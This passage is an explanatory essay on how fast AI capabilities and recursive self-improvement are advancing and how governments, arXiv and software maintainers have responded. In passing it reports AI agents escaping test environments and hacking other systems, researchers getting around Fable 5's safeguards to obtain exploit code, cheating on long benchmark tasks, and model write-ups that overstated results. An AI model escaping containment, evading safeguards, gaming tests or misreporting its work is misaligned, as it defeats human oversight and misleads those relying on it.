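The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to restart the loop soon. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he forecasts superintelligence by 2030. But he agrees with critics that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at real jobs than their test results suggest.

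A few days later Patel hosted Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he expects AI that can use robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027.

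Erdil is therefore more cautious about the next two years than about the next two decades. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probabilities is not huge and that society needs a plan in either case. Neither forecast covers gross world product. AI could outperform every expert while companies were still building the robots, power stations and factories that explosive growth would require.

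People might have little time to deal with AI's dangers even if economic growth stayed slow. In the working-paper version of his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make the risks arrive sooner, because raising output requires improving almost every link in a chain, while an attacker has to break only one. An AI system that was superhuman at programming and ordinary at everything else might add little to growth but still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

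## How fast AI has advanced, 2023 to 2026

AI could become dangerous without any earlier sign in economic growth, so researchers also try to measure AI progress directly. All their measures show fast improvement, but only some show it speeding up.

### A century in a decade

In a paper Forethought published in March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and three months later an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima. People walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they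 had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

The underlying problem, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "asymmetric acceleration", is that technology speeds up but human thought, discussion and official schedules do not. One of their examples is the American approval of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. The Food and Drug Administration had to announce meetings of its advisers at least 15 days ahead, which may be why the key meeting took place almost a month after the trial results came out. A government can shorten a notice period but can't make its advisers read ten times faster, so only part of the asymmetry is unavoidable.

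MacAskill and Moorhouse reach their forecast by multiplying growth rates. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Less than three years later, a better model cost about four cents per million. They estimate that efficiency grew roughly tenfold a year, which means the same hardware could run ten times as many copies of an equally able model. The amount of hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives their figure of 25-fold growth a year in AI research effort, compared with about 4% for human effort.

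The Forethought paper calls this 600 times faster because 2,400% is 600 times 4%. The doubling times, 2.6 months and nearly 18 years, differ by a factor of only about 80.

The next table shows what MacAskill and Moorhouse expect in the ten years after parity, the point at which AI systems contribute as much research effort as all human researchers.

| Growth over ten years | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
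|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | none | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Hardware for running models | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

Making a century of technological progress in a decade would take much less than this. Economists' estimates of the returns to research effort in the American economy imply that technology improves by about 1.25% a year when the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. For technology to improve ten times as fast, research effort would have to jump 21.5-fold at once and then grow by 40% a year, a total increase of about 620-fold over ten years (21.5 × 1.4¹⁰). Even the conservative case is more than 10,000 times larger than that and would yield over 300 years' worth of progress.

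The margin shrinks greatly if AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an equation in which extra researchers take on the work that can be done in parallel until little of it is left. The same ten-million-fold increase then raises technological growth to just under 20% a year, still somewhat more than ten times the 1.5% they use here as the usual rate. But they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially once they allow for ideas getting harder to find.

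They reply that AI could design far better experiments, and that progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could raise the average even if medicine hardly advanced. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but a century of progress in software and none in medicine would be quite different from the twentieth century.

### Longer tasks

The best-known measure of AI progress is the task time horizon. METR, an American research organisation, gives AI systems more than a hundred software tasks, times skilled people on most of them, and fits a curve showing how a system's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do. The system usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

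OpenAI's GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 197 days since the record began in 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a corrected figure of 129 days for the later period, with a range of 104 to 158. It also gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

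When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that the best models fail. Cheating also matters most on long tasks. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. All the tasks are tidier than most jobs, since a computer can score them and a newcomer can do them without knowing the project's history.

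### Cheaper answers

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving every 3.2 months. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, far faster than the average.

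Such differences are the main weakness of the series. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates by Erol and colleagues of about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another, while Cottier and colleagues found anything from 10-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance. The figures also describe abilities that some model already has, so they help predict how quickly a dangerous ability will spread to people with little money, but not when it will first appear.

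According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, close to the 2.5-fold growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. Multiplied by the 13-fold fall in cost, that gives 34-fold growth a year, somewhat above their 25-fold. Cheaper chips contribute to both numbers, so the true product is probably lower, but the two trends had not slowed by then.

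### Better experiments

Neither series shows whether AI can do the work that would speed up AI research. Researchers have to decide which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what the results mean, skills they call research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two skills on eight AI research problems, such as choosing the best training data from a large, messy collection.

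In each run, the model being tested described experiments in words, and a separate AI programmer, the same one for every participant, carried them out. Each run had a budget of 40 hours on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. A model that needed 20 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40 would score 2.

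GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Each Claude run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. A statistical test dates the change to 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

This looks like the shrinking doubling time that the acceleration premise depends on. But Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results, regardless of the time taken, and found no significant break.

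| Measure | Longer-run doubling time | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks | 6.5 months | 4.2 months |
| Efficiency of AI research experiments | 14 months | 3 months |
| Quality of the final research result | 14.6 months | no clear change |

The last two rows can both be right. Suppose an expert improves quickly for ten hours and then gains very little in the remaining thirty. A slightly better researcher might reach the expert's final score after ten hours, which counts as four times the efficiency, and then also stop improving. Efficiency can rise sharply while results improve slowly. Which row matters more depends on what holds AI companies back. Efficiency helps a lot when a company is short of computing power, but less when it has run out of good ideas.

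The problems were also easier than real research because the model always received a quick and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, two models became roughly half as efficient. Their efficiency fell by similar proportions, so there was no sign that progress is slower without the scoring method, though four problems are too few to be sure.

### Forecasters who expected too little

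The claim that change has outrun institutions covers habits of thought as well as laws, and forecasts are one of the few ways to measure those habits. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to 18.

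| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters: METR horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: solving a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | solution published in September 2026 |

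The last miss is the most striking. In December 2024, the researchers answered a question about problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Twenty-one months later, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged low scores. When ability grows exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, although it looks tiny. Wagenaar and Sagaria found a similar mistake in 1975 among people extrapolating exponential growth by intuition.

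Most forecasters did correctly expect no large effect on output or employment by now. Epoch AI also reviewed a separate set of predictions for 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly close. It was 40% for FrontierMath, against an actual 40.7%, but 20 points too low on a test of hacking. These forecasters expected a higher FrontierMath score within a year than Todd later expected by the end of 2026, even though Todd was bolder than most of his panel.

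The misses in the table are not independent either, since an unexpected speed-up in model progress after 2023 would cause them all. Earlier enthusiasts such as Good and Yudkowsky erred in the opposite direction. Todd's record shows that informed people can lag badly behind a fast trend, but also that they can catch up. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards, and a habit of thought that changes within a year is hard to describe as linear.

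### Where AI researchers still fail

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a research method, not just run good experiments on a set problem. It chose a recent training method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and gave models that had never seen the paper thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to find an equally good improvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

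The comparison is demanding because Epoch AI picked a method already known to work. Most human researchers did not discover it either, and many would have failed to find it in the same time. A fairer benchmark would be the typical result of a good researcher with the same budget, but nobody measured that.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if for a leading conference, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

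The agent did all the engineering without trouble. It reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Its failures came from poor judgement. On one question, it planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. It dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and left more than half of its model budget unspent both times. An AI reviewer it could consult never recommended acceptance, and the agent responded to the criticism mostly by adding caveats to the text instead of changing the research.

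Two papers are a tiny sample, and graders may be harsher when they know an AI wrote a paper, but a second test with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. The age of the models is a better reason for caution. Jaffe and Sherburn rate Opus 4.8 at 0.84 on their scale, about a third of Opus 5.5's score, so the verdict may already be out of date.

Other evidence points to the same gap. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on its capability index, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

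To look for original ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system compare 540 of the models' final entries with the published literature. It found none with a wholly new component, but none of the human experts' entries had one either. The experts, who had 40 hours of computing time and a score to improve, also mostly combined known methods. Much of the daily work of an AI company may be like this, in which case AI could speed it up considerably without new ideas.

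### Smooth curves and sudden outcomes

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, the information systems scholar Mohamed El Louadi (2025) argues that the data show no sign of the threshold that the phase-transition claim requires. He points to scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's prediction error and the computing power and data used to train it. These hold across more than a millionfold range of inputs with, in his words, "No phase transition, no inflection point." He adds that research spending rose from $52 billion to $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a general knowledge test, shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6. If AI were improving itself, he argues, each gain should be getting cheaper.

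The second argument is weak. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, and the best models were already at around 90%, so gains in score had to shrink however much ability improved. Progress can also accelerate while each gain takes more research effort, as long as total effort grows quickly enough.

The scaling laws are better evidence, but they relate error to computing power, not to time. If AI helped a company get ten times as much out of its chips each year, error could fall along the same smooth curve, but much faster. El Louadi calculated the line in his main graph by putting the growth of computing power into a scaling law, so the graph could not have shown a break.

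A gradual fall in a model's error rate can also produce a sudden change in what it can do, for example on a job that has 100 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong.

| Chance of error at each step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 2% | 13% | 34 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 |

Anyone who watched only this job would see models go from hopeless to reliable over a few generations, but the last column, which works like METR's horizon, shows steady progress throughout. So a sudden success at one task does not prove that progress has sped up. That success may still matter enormously if the task is breaking into a hospital's network, because the defenders need to know when the attack will work, and the average error per step is of little use to them.

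A feedback loop would be a different kind of break. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model of AI research by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. A key parameter in the model is the return to researcher quality. If AI does all the research, better algorithms keep producing better algorithms across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues think plausible for this parameter. If a third of research spending still goes to people, this happens only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A smooth rise in the share of work that AI does could therefore start the feedback loop, just as a smooth change in a control parameter can cause a phase transition.

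Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. They show that smooth scaling laws can't rule out a break, but this doesn't make one likely. El Louadi was right that nobody had observed a break when he wrote. His paper is dated 30 November 2025, and *TasteVal* finds a change of pace starting eleven days after that.

### Telling a break from fast growth

AI could speed up research without starting a runaway process. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful office photocopier, released in 1959. It saved researchers time, including those at Xerox who were designing better photocopiers. This created a feedback loop, but each round added so little that the loop died out almost at once. AI tools could likewise double the speed of research once, as everyone adopts them, after which research would continue steadily at the new rate.

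The clearest sign of something more would be doubling times that keep shrinking. *TasteVal* has only about ten months of data since the change, too little to distinguish the possibilities yet, but they soon diverge. The best model a year after Opus 5.5, which scored 2.3, would score as follows under each possibility.

| If efficiency... | Score after one year |
|---|---|
| returns to doubling every 14 months | about 4 |
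| keeps doubling every 3 months | about 37 |
| doubles in 3 months, then takes 80% as long each time | about 340 |

The third path would reach infinity after 15 months, so something would have to interrupt it before then. METR found in March 2025 that an exponential curve fitted its time horizons much better than a hyperbolic one. That comparison ended nine months before the change in *TasteVal*, and repeating it now would require harder tasks.

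Researchers also need to know why progress sped up, since a company that doubles its spending on chips would be expected to progress faster. Under its safety policy, Anthropic therefore counts AI progress as "dramatically" accelerated when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when automation, rather than more computing power, is a plausible cause.

In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. METR then published an investigation of the company, based on unusually deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's findings that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's research work probably accounted for most of the speedup. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026)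 concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a feedback loop is operating. But METR's estimate covers only one company and ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, and a speed-up at the low end would fall well short of the threshold. A second doubling of the pace, without a matching jump in computing power, would be much harder to explain as a one-time gain from new tools.

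The remaining test is whether progress still depends on people. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 reports that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked these skills. If AI systems could choose their own research questions, and progress stayed just as fast when people stopped checking the answers, AI research would have changed in kind as well as in speed.

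## How quickly institutions have responded to AI, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so governments everywhere faced the same product on the same day. If institutions adapted at one typical speed, governments should have taken about the same time to respond.

| Who acted | What they did | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | Ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | 4 months |
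| China's internet regulator | Brought rules for public generative AI services into force | 8½ months |
| US President Joe Biden | Ordered developers of the largest models to report safety tests | 11 months |
| European Union | Gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 44 months |

The slowest response took eleven times as long as the fastest, mainly because the governments used different legal tools. Italy's regulator applied a privacy law in force since 2018, objecting that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI cut off Italian users, added privacy notices, an opt-out form and an age check, and restored access within a month. China's regulator wrote new rules, but they did not need approval from an elected parliament. Biden used an executive order, which did not require Congress, so Donald Trump could revoke it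 on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict rules for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. A model that could write a poem, a contract or a computer virus did not clearly fit any category.

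EU governments settled their position on the draft AI Act six days after ChatGPT came out. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on developers of the models behind such products, and that December negotiators agreed on the main points of the final law. Lawmakers needed about a year to fit a new technology into a half-finished law. Formal adoption and a transition period, which lawmakers included to give companies time to prepare, took the remaining 32 months.

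Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the rate METR has measured since 2023, the length of the tasks AI systems can do would have grown about a thousandfold between ChatGPT's release and that date.

Lawmakers allowed for some of this change. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that threshold, or add a model that falls below it, without a new law. In 2025, before anyone could fine companies for breaching these duties, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code on how to meet them, but Meta refused.

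The rules for high-risk uses, which were in the draft from the beginning, are taking longer. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That would be more than six and a half years after the original proposal.

It is too early to judge how well enforcement works. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the problem is the exemption itself, which lawmakers could also have included if they had acted faster.

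### Two models withdrawn in one evening

In June 2026, Amodei called for activating "a slow and rickety policy apparatus", and two days later that apparatus acted against his company. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the phrase.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Both were unavailable worldwide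 by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government's response time depends on which event it is measured from. The government acted three days after the release, and the models became unavailable less than seven hours later. But David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Officials had also been working on the wider issue since April, when Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model with unusual hacking ability. That work led to an executive order on 2 June, about two months later.

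Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company worked with the government over the next two weeks and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In that narrow sense, the order worked. But Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used another model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, although it says researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre also judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The repair also inconvenienced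 users, because the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests.

### What the speed cost

The Commerce Department could act so fast because it skipped the public notice and comments that slow ordinary rulemaking. It sent an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence from now on. The government had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

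It isn't clear that the law allows this. The Commerce Department can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses a model online receives only its answers, not its weights (the numbers that make it work). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. One rule that officials cited in the letter covers military-intelligence users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners from every country.

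A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later. An emergency measure that lasts 18 days can easily end before a court decides whether it was legal, so the public may never get an answer to guide the next case.

The order also created practical problems. Rozenshtein warned that keeping foreign staff away from the models might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, similarly complains that the United States has no standard way to evaluate such risks and no remedies in proportion to them.

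Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a way around a model's safeguards on four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little skill does an attacker need to use it?
- How easily can someone find it?

If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question. A scale like this could make responses both faster and milder, because officials would know beforehand what counts as an emergency.

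Openness also suffered. In the 2 June executive order, the president disclaimed mandatory licensing and asked for a voluntary framework. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that developers would give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release under this framework. According to another Just Security analysis, courts would immediately block any attempt to require permits without a basis in statute.

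The government may not need a formal requirement. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). News came on 8 July that officials had cleared it for a broad launch. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only, since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a left-leaning think tank that regularly criticises Trump, but Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

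Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner complained in *Lawfare* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had access to it or whether companies could share their models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). This secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether a fast response is a good one. If officials clear a model in twelve days, outsiders cannot tell whether they tested it thoroughly or hardly looked at it.

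The events of June 2026 fit William Scheuerman's worry about hasty executive power better than they fit the picture of a government that can't keep up.

The government has also undone some of its earlier work. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of advanced models on the export control list. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, thirteen months before it sought a way to control Fable 5. The rule alone would not have covered people who only use a model online, but rescinding it removed some of the legal groundwork, and officials then had to improvise.

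On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president presented it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

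In December a government task force met the companies and agreed on dates. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The first deadline falls three months after signature, which is fast compared with the AI Act. But the auditors are due before the standards they will presumably apply, and the commitments are voluntary, so breaking them is not illegal.

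### More papers and software flaws than people can check

An institution can respond promptly and still fall behind because it has too much to do. arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, reacted to AI-written work three times in about a year. In late 2025 it stopped taking most computer science reviews and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review. The Decoder noted that arXiv had never officially accepted such papers, so the change mostly ended exceptions that moderators had been making. By July 2026, according to CERN Courier (2026), authors risked a year's suspension for leaving in unchecked AI output, such as references to nonexistent papers. On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month.

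Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. *Times Higher Education* reported in November that they rose again after the cap, to a record 42,152 in October. They might have risen further without it, and one month is a short trial. But the cap limits only how many papers each person can submit, and about 21,000 people submitting two each would reach October's total. Members of a research group can also take turns submitting. If AI allows many more people to write a passable paper, limiting the most prolific ones won't reduce submissions much.

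Overload also makes response time a misleading measure of how fast an institution works. Suppose moderators can check exactly as many papers as arrive today, and submissions keep doubling every two years while the moderators' capacity stays the same. A new paper would wait about two and a half months after one year and about eleven months after two. Anyone who measured only the delay would conclude that the institution had slowed down, even though every moderator was still working at the original speed.

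Software maintainers have a similar problem. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, the French technology site Clubic reported. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. VulnCheck also examined Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI had found. *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in November that 217 were marked as fixed and 4,866 more had been sent to maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix.

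That figure probably makes the maintainers look slower than they are, since some of the reports were recent and a maintainer may fix a flaw without anyone updating the list. Still, after a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. For much open-source software, that person is a volunteer. Every user then has to install the repair. Large companies can do better. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year.

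Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has hardly changed. Most of the new discoveries have not led to attacks, which is partly reassuring. But the number of recorded flaws has doubled, so the same share means twice as many exploited flaws. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited roughly 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those from 2025. Defenders also don't know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit, so they don't know which to fix first.

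### Using AI to speed up the checking

AI can help clear such backlogs if its work is easy to check. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

A proof is much stronger than a test. A program that takes a 64-bit number as input has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. A mathematical proof can cover all of them at once. Until recently, proving programs correct took so much expert work that hardly anyone did it. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

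The speed of checking matters as much as the speed of writing. When an AI system reports a possible flaw to a maintainer, a person has to work out whether to believe it. If the system sends a proof instead, a simple, well-tested program can verify every step. Checking, the slowest part of the process, then no longer depends on human attention, because nobody has to trust the AI or read thousands of lines of argument.

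However, a proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. One proof in the project shows that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The library could still give wrong answers or fail on larger inputs. And 123 libraries are a tiny part of the software people depend on, though the number could grow quickly if the work stays cheap.

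Software maintainers can leave some checking to computers, which can decide whether a proof is valid. Most government work, such as deciding whether a drug's benefits justify its side effects, cannot be checked this way. The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025 to speed up their reviews. A month later, employees told CNN that it sometimes cited studies that did not exist. Today's models are much better, but a reviewer who must look up every reference still saves less time than the speed of the AI suggests.

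### Does adoption set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think institutions will slow the effects of AI more than AI will overwhelm institutions. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, distinguishes between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products. New methods can appear every few months, but people and organisations still have to change how they work. In fields where mistakes can be fatal, adoption lags decades behind invention.

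Electric power is the classic example of such a lag. In 1900, almost twenty years after the first public power stations opened, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share did not reach half until about 1920. Factory owners gained little by replacing the steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which required new factories and managers who knew how to run them.

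Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They count electricity and the internet as normal too. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that will act on society from outside.

If they are right, the slow adaptation described in the bounded-adaptation premise is partly protective. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt an AI system becomes dependent on it just as slowly, so it has those years to discover what goes wrong.

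In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan joined the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani to make a somewhat different case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. They disagree with people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, a group in which they include many of the AI industry's chief executives and some of its strongest critics. They also disagree with people who treat today's institutions as fixed and want to shape the technology to fit them.

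In medicine, their example, one side expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and the other answers that clinical trials take years, so faster drug discovery won't help much. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow but ask whether drug testing could become faster, for instance by using more computer simulations. They see institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they think the most neglected defence against AI's risks is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

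The record since 2022 supports their view that governments' response times depend heavily on choices that can be made differently, such as the AI Act's two-year transition. It gives less support to the idea that slow adoption will keep people safe.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the 2025 essay, oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. A better objection is that some dangerous uses don't require wide adoption. A criminal needs only one working copy and a target, whereas a hospital has to buy an AI system, train its staff and satisfy regulators. AI research doesn't depend on wide adoption either, because it takes place in a few companies that use their own models as soon as the models work. The feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe could therefore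 speed up even while most offices are slow to adopt AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the first of these by arguing that an attacker with a capable model still has to get past defences that do not depend on the model, such as email filters and fraud checks, and that defenders can use AI as well. The low share of flaws that are exploited is some evidence for this, since finding a weakness evidently does not guarantee that an attacker can profit from it.

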